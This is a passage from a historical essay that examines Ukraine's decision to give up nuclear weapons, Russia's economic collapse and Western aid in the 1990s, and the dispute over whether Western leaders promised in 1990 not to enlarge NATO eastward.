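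An NGO gave members of the Rada translations of both articles. According to Sinovets and Budjeryn, the members asked the next day for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's article and no more of Miller's. The Rada nevertheless voted to join the NPT in November 1994.

Mearsheimer made several forecasts that later events can test:

| Forecast in 1993 | What happened |
|---|---|
| No state would give Ukraine a meaningful guarantee | Correct. No state was obliged to fight for it in 2014 or 2022 |
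| Crimea and the Russian minority could become causes of conflict | Correct. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and cited the protection of Russian speakers in both years |
| Ukraine would probably keep its weapons whatever other states did | Wrong. They were gone by June 1996 |
| Russia would eventually defeat Ukraine's army | Ukraine lost Crimea almost without fighting in 2014. In 2022 it drove Russian forces back from Kyiv, and with Western arms it was still fighting almost three years later |
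| American troops would probably not return to Europe in large numbers to check Russia | Doubtful. The United States sent about 20,000 more in 2022 |

Mearsheimer was right about the danger from Russia, but he wrongly predicted that Ukraine would keep its weapons. Miller's warnings were mostly about what would happen if Ukraine kept them, so they were never tested. The members of the NPT did extend it indefinitely in May 1995, which would have been harder with a new nuclear power in Europe. But the case for disarming also depended on Ukraine being reasonably safe without the weapons, which it was not after 2014.

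Nobody can test whether a Ukrainian deterrent would have prevented the invasions. Nuclear weapons do not always protect territory. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region in 2024. The Lugar Center's *The Role of Nuclear Weapons During the Crisis in Ukraine* argues that they would probably not have helped much in Crimea in 2014, when Russian soldiers without insignia took over before Kyiv could organise a defence. Advancing on the capital, as Russia did in 2022, would have been much riskier if Ukraine had had nuclear weapons. Russia's own nuclear weapons helped deter the United States from sending troops that year, because it feared escalation.

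### What keeping them might have cost

Pifer tells Ukrainians who regret disarming that Ukraine would have been a different country if it had kept the nuclear weapons. Keeping them would have blocked close ties with the United States and NATO, large American and European aid programmes, and Western support for loans from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Ukraine would also have had to pay for an enrichment plant and new warheads while its economy was collapsing, with prices rising about a hundredfold in 1993 alone. Horbulin, who ran Ukraine's national security council when the country joined the NPT, calls the renewed debate about the decision "completely groundless" in *Nuclear Disarmament of Ukraine*.

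Unlike the expense, the isolation would have been a choice by other governments, and Mearsheimer was urging Washington not to isolate Ukraine. American sanctions on India and Pakistan after their 1998 nuclear tests were mostly gone by the end of 2001. But Ukraine was a new state that depended on Russia for much of its oil and gas, and it could hardly count on withstanding three years of isolation.

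Russia might also have attacked early. When Ukraine paused the withdrawal of tactical weapons in 1992, Russian officials warned that those left there "may be destroyed at their current locations", according to an American intelligence report that Sinovets cites. A Ukrainian attempt to take over the launch system would have given Russia the classic motive for preventive war, which is that a rival is about to become much stronger. By contrast, few people in Kyiv in the early 1990s expected Russia to start a major war against a disarmed Ukraine. Pifer concedes that the outcome could well have been different if more of them had.

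Disarming was therefore a defensible choice in 1994, but the terms were lopsided. Ukraine gave up weapons that would take years and a great deal of money to replace. It received fuel in return, but the promises about its borders carried no penalty for violations, and no one was obliged to enforce them. Ukraine's foreign ministry called the memorandum "a monument to short-sightedness", as quoted by the Kyiv Independent in 2024.

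Blair had proposed a slower exchange in 1993. Ukraine would have moved its warheads into depots on its own territory, with American, Russian and Ukrainian inspectors on site. It would have had seven years to eliminate them while the parties worked out its security and economic aid. Ukraine would have kept its bargaining power for longer, and Russia would have had to consider the Americans at the depots before using force. But the seven years would have run out by the end of 2001, more than a decade before Russia took Crimea.

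## 1991 to 1998: economic collapse and the aid that was offered

While governments bargained over the weapons, the Russian economy was collapsing. By official figures, output fell by about 42% between 1990 and 1998, compared with a little over a quarter in the United States during the Great Depression of 1929 to 1933. Prices rose about 26-fold during 1992, which wiped out most people's savings. About a third of the population had incomes below the official subsistence level that year. That share fell to about a fifth by 1997, then rose again after the government defaulted on its debts in August 1998.

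Men also died younger. The Swedish economist Anders Åslund, in *The Myth of Output Collapse after Communism* (2000), gives male life expectancy as 64.4 years in 1989, 57.3 in 1994 and 61.3 in 1998. The 1989 figure was unusually high because a Soviet campaign against alcohol had added two or three years in the mid-1980s, but the 1994 figure was well below the level before the campaign. Åslund attributes some of the fall to cheaper vodka and, more tentatively, most of it to psychological shock.

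### How far the figures overstate the fall

Åslund, who had advised the Russian government until January 1994, argued that most of the lost output had never existed or had gone unrecorded. Officially, Russian output in 1995 was 65.3% of its 1991 level. Åslund added the unofficial economy, meaning businesses that hid from the tax authorities or that statisticians missed, which raised the figure to 85.5%. He also cut the 1991 starting point by 9%, because Soviet factories had made many things nobody wanted. In his example, canneries turned good fresh fish into something often inedible, and the national accounts recorded the processing as added value. Dividing 85.5 by 0.91 gives 94, so on his figures output fell by only 6% from 1991 to 1995.

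Both corrections are shaky. The estimate of the unofficial economy assumes that electricity use moves in line with output. But Åslund writes that the region's economies at first used more energy for each unit of output, which would make an estimate based on electricity too high. The 9% is the fall in industry's share of the economy, and treating all of it as waste ignores useful factories that closed because they had lost their suppliers or customers. Statisticians were also revising the official figures upwards as they found unrecorded firms, so he may have counted some of those firms twice.

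A fall in output of about a third between 1991 and 1995 is easier to defend. In a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Gavrilenkov and Koen (1994) put the decline at no more than a third when official figures still showed a half, and later official figures came close to their estimate. Gavrilenkov and Koen also thought households had lost much less than the fall in output suggests. Cuts in military spending are one likely reason. Åslund estimates that the military took about a quarter of Soviet output in the late 1980s, and Russia quickly cut that share to about 3%. When a factory stops making tanks, output falls, but households lose nothing directly unless a member worked there.

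### From free prices to default

On 2 January 1992 the Russian government freed most prices. Yegor Gaidar, the economist in charge of the reforms, thought he had little choice. Soviet planners had ordered farms and factories to deliver goods at low fixed prices, and by late 1991 they could no longer enforce the orders. Shops were empty, and Gaidar feared that the cities would run out of food. Once sellers could charge what buyers would pay, goods began to return to the shops within days. But people had savings they had been unable to spend, and prices rose 245% in January.

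That jump need not have led to years of high inflation. Jeffrey Sachs, an American economist who had advised Poland's reformers, was then advising Gaidar. In *What I did in Russia*, Sachs (2012) blames the central bank for the inflation. Viktor Gerashchenko, who took over the bank in mid-1992, told Sachs that he planned to expand the money supply by around 30% a month to get factories working again.

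The new countries at first kept the Soviet rouble, which made things worse because each had a central bank that could issue credit in it. A country that did so could buy more goods, while the resulting inflation spread to all the others. For more than a year, the IMF favoured keeping the rouble rather than urging the countries to introduce their own currencies.

The government also kept controls on some prices, including those of oil and other raw materials. Anyone with an export licence could buy these goods at the low Russian price and sell them abroad at the world price. The people who grew rich this way had good reason to oppose further reform.

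Between 1992 and mid-1994 the government privatised medium and large state enterprises. It turned more than 16,500 of them into companies with shares, gave every citizen a voucher, and held auctions where people could exchange vouchers for shares. More than 40 million Russians became shareholders. GAO's *Foreign Assistance* (2000) explains that the government won over factory managers and parliament by letting managers and workers acquire a majority of their own company. However, these new owners had little incentive to cut jobs or reorganise.

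The loans-for-shares sales of late 1995 did far more damage to the reputation of reform. The government needed cash, and Yeltsin wanted the support of rich businessmen in the 1996 election. Banks lent the government about $1 billion and took large stakes in oil and metals companies as security. The government had until September 1996 to repay the loans and recover the shares, but few insiders expected it to do so. The banks that ran the auctions generally won them, at low prices and without foreign competition. IMF staff raised concerns in October and December 1995, but both times recommended paying Russia its next instalments.

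Inflation was coming down, but the government still collected too little tax. Some large energy companies did not pay their taxes, partly because their own customers, including military bases, did not pay them. The government covered the gap with short-term bonds, which paid up to 150% a year above inflation before the 1996 election. Foreign investors put in large sums during 1997, then became alarmed as a financial crisis spread from Asia and oil prices fell. On 17 August 1998 the government stopped paying its domestic debt and let the rouble fall. The currency soon lost three-quarters of its value, and about half of Russia's banks failed. The crash also made Russian goods much cheaper than imports, and industry grew by about 8% in 1999.

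### What outsiders offered

The most ambitious plan came before the Soviet Union broke up. In the spring of 1991 Allison and the Soviet economist Grigory Yavlinsky led a project at Harvard that proposed a "Grand Bargain", in which the West would pay for democratic and market reforms as Moscow carried them out. Sachs, who worked on it, estimated the cost at $30 billion a year for five years, in grants and very cheap loans. The G7 group of large industrial democracies turned Gorbachev down that July. Michael Boskin, President Bush's chief economic adviser, recalled in The Japan Times that the leaders of Britain, France and Germany called Bush every week to plead for a $100 billion rescue, and that the Soviet Union got only "some small aid and technical assistance".

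In April 1992 Bush and Kohl announced a $24 billion package for Russia. It consisted of $11 billion from individual governments (mostly credit to buy food), $6 billion for a fund to support the rouble, $4.5 billion from the IMF and development banks, and $2.5 billion in postponed debt payments. Some of this repeated earlier promises, and some never arrived. Åslund's *Russia and the International Financial Institutions* (2000) estimates that Western governments provided over $12 billion in trade credits that year. He argues that this money mostly enriched commodity traders and did nothing for reform. The IMF lent another $1 billion in August, after Gaidar's team had lost much of its influence.

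The table compares announced and delivered sums, using figures from GAO's *Former Soviet Union* (1992), its later report and Åslund.

| Offer | Announced | Delivered | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| All donors to the Soviet Union and its successors, 1990–92 | $91bn | $40bn | 19% of the pledges were grants |
| Fund to support the rouble, 1992 | $6bn | Nothing | Loan |
| World Bank to Russia, 1992–2000 | $11.8bn | $7.5bn | Loans |
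| IMF rescue, July 1998 | $11.2bn | $4.8bn | Loan |
| European Union technical assistance to Russia, 1991–2000 | $2.7bn | $1.6bn | Grants |

Germany made well over half of the pledges in the first row, and much of its money was tied to the withdrawal of Soviet troops from the former East Germany. Confusing pledges with payments could make the West look very generous. The Heritage Foundation's *Restructuring Aid to Russia* said that Russia had "received" $90 billion since 1990, almost exactly what donors had pledged to all the republics together.

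The Freedom Support Act of October 1992, the main American aid law, authorised $410 million in direct aid to the former Soviet republics and a $12 billion increase in the American contribution to the IMF. By September 2000 the United States had spent $2.3 billion under the act in Russia, mainly on advisers, training and exchanges. The IMF had lent Russia $22.2 billion by then, but made its first large loan only in 1995. Grants made up about 11% of the $36 billion that Russia received from the five main programmes GAO examined.

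A broader American government estimate put total aid to Russia at $66 billion by September 1998, excluding trade credits and food loans. That was a little under $10 billion a year, or about 0.05% of the G7's combined national income of roughly $19 trillion. The Marshall Plan cost the United States about 1.1% of its national income a year, about twenty times the share, and most of it was grants. Even the Grand Bargain would have cost the G7 less than 0.2% of its income.

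But a modest sum for the donors could be enormous in Russia, because the rouble was cheap. In December 1991 Sachs asked for about $15 billion a year for Russia alone, nearly a fifth of Russia's 1992 output at the market exchange rate. By an IMF estimate that Åslund uses, Russia also supplied the other former Soviet republics with about $18 billion in credit and cheap goods in 1992, more than the West lent Russia that year.

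### Whether more aid would have helped

Sachs thinks the West refused Russia the help it had given Poland. Western governments had raised $1 billion to back the Polish currency, let Poland suspend its debt payments, and by 1991 agreed to cancel half of what it owed. Senior G7 finance officials came to Moscow in November 1991 to secure repayment of Soviet debts. Sachs recalls them warning Gaidar that ships carrying food aid would turn around if Russia stopped paying. Russia ran out of cash by February 1992 anyway. That spring, he writes, the American diplomat Lawrence Eagleburger told him there would be no large-scale support in an election year. Sachs believed grants and debt relief would have paid for pensions and health care, which would have kept enough public support for the reforms to succeed.

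Åslund agrees that the West missed a great opportunity in early 1992, but he puts more weight on how partial the reforms were. He finds that output held up better in the former communist countries that reformed more. Differences in reform account for 34% of the variation in official output figures and 48% in his revised ones. Part of that increase comes from how he revised the figures, because he gives countries credit for shrinking their industry, which he says the keenest reformers did most. Countries close to western Europe may also have found it easier to reform and to grow.

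A third view is that aid could achieve little without a working state. GAO's main lesson was that aid has limited effect unless the recipients broadly agree on reform, which Russians did not. The economist Joseph Stiglitz wanted Russia to build effective institutions before it privatised, according to History News Network's *The Lost Opportunity to Set Post-Soviet Russia on a Stable Course*. The World Bank's experience supports this view. By the end of 1995 it had approved $3.4 billion for investment projects in Russia but had paid out only $278 million. A $70 million loan to help pay unemployment benefits took two years to take effect. Russian officials were also reluctant to borrow for social needs, though that is an argument for grants instead of loans. Debt relief needs even less administration, since a government doesn't need an efficient ministry to stop paying its creditors.

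Poland had generous aid, rapid reform and broad political agreement all at once, so its recovery cannot settle the dispute. By 1995 its official output had almost returned to its 1989 level. It received about $36 billion in aid between 1989 and 1994, roughly twice as much per person as Russia had received by 1998, although the two totals may not count quite the same things. Poland also hoped to join the European Community, and no other country was issuing its currency. Sachs himself stresses that Russia was a much harder case.

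Countries that had only reform or only aid would be more revealing. Yugoslavia got no Western aid for the reform programme Sachs helped design in 1990. Inflation fell sharply in the first half of the year, which suggests that reform could begin to work without aid. But the country then broke up. Sachs thinks aid might have helped the government survive, but Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, was determined to bring it down.

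Russia's own record is more useful, because both the aid and the government's commitment to reform changed from year to year. In 1995 the IMF lent $6.8 billion, about 2% of Russian output, and the government cut subsidies to enterprises by 7.1% of output. Inflation fell to 22% the next year. In 1996 the IMF agreed a new $10.2 billion loan programme, largely to help Yeltsin win re-election, and the budget deficit grew from 5.7% to 8.4% of output. The money seems to have helped when the government was ready to act, but otherwise to have allowed it to delay.

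The case for more aid is therefore strongest for the first half of 1992, when Gaidar was ready to act and got almost no useful help. Debt relief and grants would have cost the West little and might have kept him in office longer. They probably would not have prevented most of the depression, because the speaker of parliament was already calling for the government to resign in January, and parliament later put Gerashchenko in charge of the central bank. Ending the shared rouble sooner would also have helped, and that required advice more than money.

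### What Russians made of it

Russian voters rejected a return to Communist rule in 1996, when Yeltsin beat the Communist candidate by 54% to 40% in the second round of the presidential election. Åslund took the weakness of former communist parties as a sign that living standards had not collapsed. But Russians came to prefer a strong leader to democracy. In 1991, when pollsters asked which Russia should rely on, 51% chose democracy and 39% chose a leader with a strong hand. By 2002, only 21% chose democracy and 70% chose the strong leader, as the Pew Research Center reported in *Russia's Weakened Democratic Embrace* (2006). The events of the 1990s probably caused much of that change, but Putin was a popular president by 2002, so some respondents may have been endorsing him.

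Åslund distrusts such polls, noting that East Germans reported great improvements on every specific question about their lives but insisted that things in general had got worse. His example is a good reason not to measure living standards by opinion polls, but the polls still matter because whether people support democracy depends on what they believe happened to them.

The depression alone did not turn most Russians against the United States. In December 1998, four months after the default, about two-thirds still told the polling centre VTsIOM that they had a good opinion of the country. By May 1999, after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, only about a third did.

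Russian officials later encouraged a darker view of the decade. *Russian illusions* (Whitmore, 2026) traces a popular story that Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state from 1997 to 2001, thought it unfair for Russia alone to control Siberia's riches. She never said so. The story came from a retired KGB general who claimed in 2006 to have read her mind, and the secretary of Russia's Security Council repeated it as fact in 2015.

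## 1990 to 1999: what was said about NATO, and the decision to enlarge it

Another Russian grievance rests on a statement by James Baker, the American secretary of state. On 9 February 1990 he told Gorbachev that if a united Germany belonged to NATO, the alliance would not move "one inch to the east". Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in March 1999. Whether this enlargement broke a promise depends on exactly what Western leaders said, which territory they meant, whether their statements were binding, and how Soviet leaders understood them.

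### What Western leaders said in 1990

By early 1990 East Germany was collapsing. It belonged to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and well over 300,000 Soviet troops were still there. Gorbachev thought the troops gave him plenty of leverage. In January he told his advisers that no one should count on a united Germany joining NATO, because "the presence of our troops will not allow this", according to notes in the archive of the Wilson Center, an American research institute.

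Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, wanted to make unification easier for Moscow to accept. In a speech at Tutzing on 31 January 1990, he asked NATO to declare that it would not expand "closer to the border of the Soviet Union", whatever happened in the Warsaw Pact. He was more specific in a private talk with the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, on 6 February. In the British record, FCO's *Secretary of State's call on Herr Genscher* (1990), Genscher says that not extending NATO "applied to other states beside the GDR", meaning East Germany. He says the Russians needed some assurance that if Poland left the Warsaw Pact one day, it would not join NATO the next.

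Baker met Gorbachev in the Kremlin three days later. He argued that a neutral Germany might build its own nuclear weapons, and that American troops could stay in Europe only through NATO. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1990) records that he then offered "no extension of NATO's jurisdiction for forces of NATO" by even an inch eastward if American troops stayed in a Germany inside the alliance. Later he asked whether Gorbachev would prefer a united Germany outside NATO with no American troops, or one tied to NATO with an assurance that NATO's jurisdiction would not extend eastward.

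The American government blacked out Gorbachev's immediate answer before releasing its record of the conversation. In the Soviet version, the National Security Archive's *Record of Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and James Baker* (1990), Gorbachev promises to think everything over but adds that "a broadening of the NATO zone is not acceptable". Baker replies, "We agree with that." Gorbachev ends by saying he cannot draw a conclusion yet. Baker is also firmer in the Soviet record, where he says the coming talks on Germany should guarantee that NATO's military organisation does not spread east. In the American record, he says only that they "might achieve this kind of an outcome".

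Kohl came to Moscow the next day. In the Soviet record, National Security Archive's *From the One-on-One Conversation of M S Gorbachev with H Kohl* (1990), he says that "NATO should not expand its scope". In the West German record, he refers specifically to the territory of East Germany. Gorbachev was still pressing for a Germany outside both alliances, and mentioned India and China as great countries that belonged to neither. Meanwhile, Genscher told the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that NATO would not expand to the east, and that this "also applies in general".

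The American position was already changing. White House officials saw that NATO could hardly promise to defend only half of a member state. On 9 February, the day Baker met Gorbachev, President Bush wrote to Kohl suggesting a "special military status" for East Germany inside NATO instead. On 13 February Kohl told Bush by telephone that Moscow wanted to negotiate over Germany's neutrality but "we can win that point", according to the transcript published by RRCHNM, a history centre at George Mason University. Kohl adopted Bush's phrase at Camp David, two weeks after the letter.

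### The treaty of September 1990

Moscow's bargaining position weakened through the spring. On 18 March, East Germans voted heavily for parties that wanted rapid unification. In May, Baker brought Gorbachev nine assurances, none of which mentioned Poland or Hungary. They included talks on cutting conventional forces and short-range nuclear weapons, a German renunciation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, time for Soviet troops to leave, and a bigger role for the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a forum to which nearly every European state belonged. They also included a promise to adapt NATO to the changes in Europe, which the National Security Archive's *Washington Camp David Summit 30 Years Ago* (2020) describes as turning it from a military alliance into a political one.

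Gorbachev also needed money, though he told the Americans he wanted a loan, not a gift. Robert Gates, then Bush's deputy national security adviser, later wrote that "we were trying to bribe the Soviets out of Germany". At the Washington summit on 31 May, Bush suggested that the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 left Germany free to choose its own alliance. Gorbachev agreed, to the dismay of his advisers. The same principle left Poland free to choose its alliance too. In July he accepted a united Germany in NATO, and in September Kohl promised him 12 billion marks and an interest-free loan of 3 billion more.

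The two German states, the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France signed the final treaty on 12 September. Soviet troops had to leave eastern Germany by the end of 1994. Until they left, Germany could station only units outside NATO's command there. After that, German units assigned to NATO could move in, but foreign troops and nuclear weapons could not be stationed or deployed there. A late addition let the German government decide what "deployed" meant, provided it took the other signatories' security into account. The treaty placed no limit on NATO beyond Germany's eastern border.

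### Which territory they meant

Historians agree that most of these words were said but disagree about their scope. *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia* (Kramer 2009) argues that they concerned only East Germany, as does *NATO's Eastward Enlargement* (Adomeit 2018), a paper for the German government's security academy. The strongest opposing case is in *NATO Expansion* (National Security Archive 2017), a collection of declassified documents edited by Savranskaya and Blanton. It finds "a cascade of assurances" that were "not at all narrowly limited" to East Germany. *Deal or No Deal* (Shifrinson 2016) argues that the United States made an informal pledge and that informal pledges count.

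The table applies the narrow and wide readings to the same statements. One of the statements is a speech by Manfred Wörner, then NATO's secretary general, which Vladimir Putin quoted in Munich in 2007 as a broken guarantee.

| Statement in 1990 | Case for East Germany only | Case for a wider assurance | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genscher to Hurd, 6 February | Private talk between allies | He named Poland | Wider, but not said to Moscow |
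| Baker to Gorbachev, 9 February | The subject was Germany | "East" had no stated limit | East Germany, loosely worded |
| Kohl to Gorbachev, 10 February | The German record names East Germany | The Soviet record names no territory | East Germany |
| Genscher to Shevardnadze, 10 February | A sounding before negotiations | He said it applied "in general" | Wider |
| Wörner's speech, 17 May | He was discussing where NATO would put troops | He called it a security guarantee | East Germany |
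| Treaty, 12 September | Its limits cover only eastern Germany | It recorded only part of the understanding | East Germany |

Kramer's best evidence is the timing. In early February no East European government was asking to join NATO. The first hint of interest came from Hungary's foreign minister on 20 February. The Polish prime minister was so worried about Germany that he wanted Soviet troops to stay. Gorbachev expected the Warsaw Pact to survive, so he had no reason to ask for a promise about its members. Baker's letter to Kohl after the talk also suggests that Baker was thinking of Germany. He inferred from Gorbachev's objection to a wider NATO zone that "NATO in its current zone might be acceptable", which meant that West Germany could stay in NATO.

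Kramer overstates his case when he writes that enlargement beyond Germany was not on the agenda in any NATO capital. Genscher had raised it with Hurd three days before Baker saw Gorbachev, though Britain published the record of that conversation only in 2010, after Kramer's article. Kramer also quotes Gorbachev as objecting to an expansion of NATO's zone "[to the GDR]", but Kramer added the bracketed words himself. Adomeit knew the British record and replies that exploratory remarks are not guarantees, which is fair. He is less convincing when he denies that Baker took his wording from Genscher, because Kramer, who is on Adomeit's side of the dispute, describes Baker doing so.

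A more general problem for the narrow reading is that a promise to keep NATO out of East Germany would have been of little use to Moscow if NATO could expand into Poland, on the far side of it. A listener could reasonably think the larger promise was implied. But the same logic is also a problem for the wide reading, because Moscow gave up the smaller promise. From October 1990 NATO's collective defence commitment covered all of Germany, and the Soviet Union had signed the treaty that made this possible. If "one inch" no longer applied to the territory Baker was plainly discussing, it is hard to see how it still applied to countries he never mentioned.

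### Whether the words bound anyone

A spoken assurance can bind a state. In 1933 the international court in The Hague held Norway to one that its foreign minister had given Denmark about Greenland. But Baker was describing one side of a possible exchange, and Gorbachev did not accept it that day. Baker also could not commit the other fifteen members of NATO. The editors who published the Gorbachev Foundation's copy of the record note that Gorbachev never asked for the pledge in writing, although he negotiated for seven more months and got written limits on German troops and weapons.

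Shifrinson answers, correctly, that great powers often rely on unwritten understandings. In 1962 President Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the deal that ended the Cuban missile crisis, and he kept his word. But that promise was specific and each side did its part within months, whereas the final bargain in 1990 had different terms from Baker's offer.

Shifrinson's case is stronger on the general impression the Americans gave. He argues that they led Gorbachev to expect a European order that included the Soviet Union, while they worked to keep NATO, and their own leading role, at the centre of it. In *Correspondence* (Maass and Shifrinson 2017), Richard Maass criticised Shifrinson's article but accepted that American leaders had offered to limit NATO. He objected that whether they made the offer is a separate question from whether later enlargement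 was wrong or what harm it did.

Gorbachev gave different accounts of what he had understood. In 2009 he told the German newspaper *Bild* that Kohl, Baker and others had assured him NATO would not move "one centimetre to the east". In 2014 he told a Russian interviewer that nobody had discussed NATO expansion in those years. Adomeit treats the 2014 statement as Gorbachev finally admitting the truth, but in the same interview Gorbachev called enlargement a violation of the spirit of the assurances he had received. The two statements are compatible if he believed he had an understanding about how the West would behave but knew he had no agreement about Poland.

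The plainest assurance came after the treaty. In the summer of 1991, Wörner told visitors from the Russian parliament, all allies of Yeltsin, that he and 13 of NATO's 16 members opposed expansion, and that he would speak against membership for Poland and Romania. This assurance could not have been given in exchange for German unification, which had already happened, but the people about to govern Russia had heard it. When Western leaders enlarged NATO, they reversed what several of them had told Moscow to expect, though they did not break a treaty or a firm promise.

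### "A partnership and not a membership"

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union that December. By 1993 Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia wanted to join NATO, and in April their leaders pressed Clinton about it when they came to Washington for the opening of the Holocaust Museum. Yeltsin seemed to give way in August, when he signed a statement in Warsaw expressing understanding for Poland's wish to join. Back in Moscow he changed his mind, and on 15 September he wrote to Clinton that "the spirit" of the 1990 treaty ruled out expanding the NATO zone to the east.

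Clinton's officials were divided over enlargement. A State Department memorandum that month proposed a timetable for admitting new members, beginning with Central Europe and ending in 2005 with Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. Although it proposed admitting Russia, it described NATO's task for the next generation as "containing and coopting Russian power". The Pentagon wanted to avoid new defence commitments and preferred the Partnership for Peace. Any European state could join the Partnership, train with NATO forces and consult NATO if it felt threatened, but NATO would not have to defend its partners.

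Warren Christopher, the secretary of state, took the partnership plan to Moscow on 22 October. Yeltsin was in no position to quarrel with Washington, because less than three weeks earlier he had ordered the army to shell the Russian parliament, and Clinton had phoned two days later to support him, as *Bill and Boris* (2018) recounts. According to the American cable on the meeting, printed in the National Security Archive's *Russian president led to believe Partnership for Peace was alternative to expanded NATO* (2018), Yeltsin asked Christopher to confirm that all the countries of the region would be on an equal footing and that there would be "a partnership and not a membership". Christopher said yes, there would not even be an associate status. Yeltsin called the idea "a stroke of genius". Christopher mentioned only afterwards that NATO would look at membership as "a longer term eventuality".

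Christopher wrote in his memoirs that Yeltsin had misunderstood, perhaps because he had been drinking. The cable makes that hard to believe, because Yeltsin asked the right question and got a misleading answer. James Goldgeier, the main historian of Clinton's decision, also treats the assurances as misleading in *Promises Made, Promises Broken* (Goldgeier 2016). In Christopher's defence, the administration had not yet decided to enlarge NATO, and he did mention later membership, though only after Yeltsin had stopped worrying.

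NATO launched the partnership in January 1994. Clinton described it differently in Prague and Moscow, and although both descriptions could be true, each audience heard the part it wanted to hear. In Prague he agreed with the Czech president, Václav Havel, that the partnership was a first step to full membership. He then told reporters that the question was no longer whether NATO would take in new members "but when and how". In Moscow a few days later he told Yeltsin that the partnership was "the real thing now".

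The Central Europeans had little patience for the partnership. Poland's president, Lech Wałęsa, told Clinton in Prague that Russia signed agreements with a pen in one hand and a grenade in the other. He wanted Poland to join NATO while Russia was still weak. Poland saw a commitment problem, because even if Yeltsin's goodwill was genuine, nobody could say what a stronger Russia under another president would do. Havel answered that isolating Russia was neither possible nor desirable. Clinton admitted that the allies did not yet agree on guaranteeing anyone's security, partly because "the reaction in Russia could be the reverse of what we want". He described the partnership as insurance that would let NATO move quickly if Russia turned hostile.

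### The clash in Budapest

During 1994 supporters of enlargement gained ground in Washington. Richard Holbrooke took over European affairs at the State Department that summer and began pushing enlargement forward. In November the Republicans, who wanted to move faster, won control of Congress. Clinton kept reassuring Yeltsin. In a telephone call in July he said he wanted to focus on the partnership. At the White House in late September he said that NATO's growth would mean "inclusion, not exclusion", that it had no imminent timetable, and that there would be no surprises. He did not exclude Russian membership. Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, noted that the German defence minister had said Russia could never join, while the American defence secretary, William Perry, had not ruled it out. Yeltsin replied that Perry was the smarter of the two.

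On 1 December the NATO allies announced a study, to be finished in 1995, of how they would admit new members. Andrei Kozyrev, the Russian foreign minister, was in Brussels to sign Russia's partnership documents, but after reading the announcement he refused to sign them. Clinton wrote to Yeltsin that Kozyrev had misunderstood the announcement, and Yeltsin wrote back that he could not agree.

Four days later the leaders of the CSCE's member states met in Budapest, where the presidents also signed the memorandum on Ukraine's security. Clinton's staff had scheduled eight hours in the city for him and no private meeting with Yeltsin. Talbott later called Clinton's speech "all yin and no yang", sure to please the Central Europeans and infuriate the Russians. Yeltsin then told the gathering that Europe was "in danger of plunging into a cold peace", and that the idea that one capital could manage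 the world was a dangerous illusion. Clinton was furious. According to a memorandum by his Russia adviser, Nicholas Burns, he did not want to be "used any more as a prop by Yeltsin", but he also wondered whether to be franker with the Russians about the timetable. The National Security Archive obtained Burns's memorandum through a lawsuit.

Thomas Pickering, the American ambassador in Moscow, suggested telling Yeltsin outright that NATO would make no decisions before Russia's presidential election in June 1996 and admit no one before the end of the century. Vice President Al Gore gave Yeltsin part of that assurance when he visited him in hospital in December 1994, ruling out new members in 1995. Gore compared NATO and Russia to two spacecraft that had to match orbits before docking. Yeltsin agreed, but noted that sudden movements could be dangerous. Russia's foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev,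 kept asking for written assurances, which the Americans declined to give.

On 21 December Perry learned at a White House meeting that Clinton meant to enlarge NATO soon after the 1996 elections. Perry would have preferred several more years of partnership first, and later wrote that he deeply regretted the decision. Three days after the meeting, Clinton wrote to Yeltsin that NATO would develop "gradually and openly", but did not mention a date.

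The ambiguity largely ended when Clinton and Yeltsin met in Moscow on 10 May 1995. Yeltsin said that he saw "nothing but humiliation" for Russia in enlargement, and that agreeing to it would betray the Russian people. Clinton answered that he would not speed the process up but would keep saying no if Yeltsin asked him to slow it down. He admitted that one motive was support for enlargement among voters in Wisconsin, Illinois and Ohio. They then agreed that NATO would only study the question until both men had faced re-election, and that Yeltsin would join the partnership and tone down his criticism. Clinton also held out the prospect of G7 membership and a special relationship with NATO.

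After that, Russia could no longer complain that the Americans had hidden their plans. Yeltsin knew that enlargement was coming and got what he could in return for not obstructing it, chiefly help with his re-election. Washington also wanted a relationship between NATO and Russia, which required Russian consent. But as Talbott had accurately written in a memorandum before the summit, enlargement would go ahead even if the Russians blocked progress on that relationship.

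Russian officials began to draw arguments from what was said in 1990. In January 1996 Yevgeny Primakov, the new foreign minister, compiled the Western assurances from 1990. In the National Security Archive's translation, he accepted that the treaty's limits applied to East Germany, but insisted that Baker had been "talking about something greater". In February the State Department sent its embassies a rebuttal, calling the Russian claims "specious". The department was right about the treaty, but it wrongly described one of Genscher's statements as applying only to East Germany and did not address what Baker had said to Gorbachev.

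### The argument over enlargement

The best-known critic was George Kennan, the American diplomat who had first proposed the policy of containing the Soviet Union. In his February 1997 *New York Times* article, *A Fateful Error*, he called enlargement "the most fateful error of American policy in the entire post-cold-war era". He expected it to inflame nationalism and militarism in Russia, harm Russian democracy and turn Russian foreign policy against the West. He saw no reason for East-West relations to centre on who would be allied with whom in some imaginary future war.

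That June fifty former senators, officials, officers and scholars sent Clinton an open letter calling the plan "a policy error of historic proportions". They included Sam Nunn, whose programme was then paying to scrap Russian missiles, Robert McNamara, a former defence secretary, and the veteran arms negotiator Paul Nitze. They predicted that enlargement would strengthen the opponents of democracy in Russia, lead Russians to question the whole post-Cold War settlement, and make the Russian parliament less willing to ratify START II, a 1993 treaty that would have cut long-range warheads further. They also warned of a new dividing line between the countries that joined and those that didn't. They wanted the European Union to open to new members first, along with a stronger Partnership for Peace.

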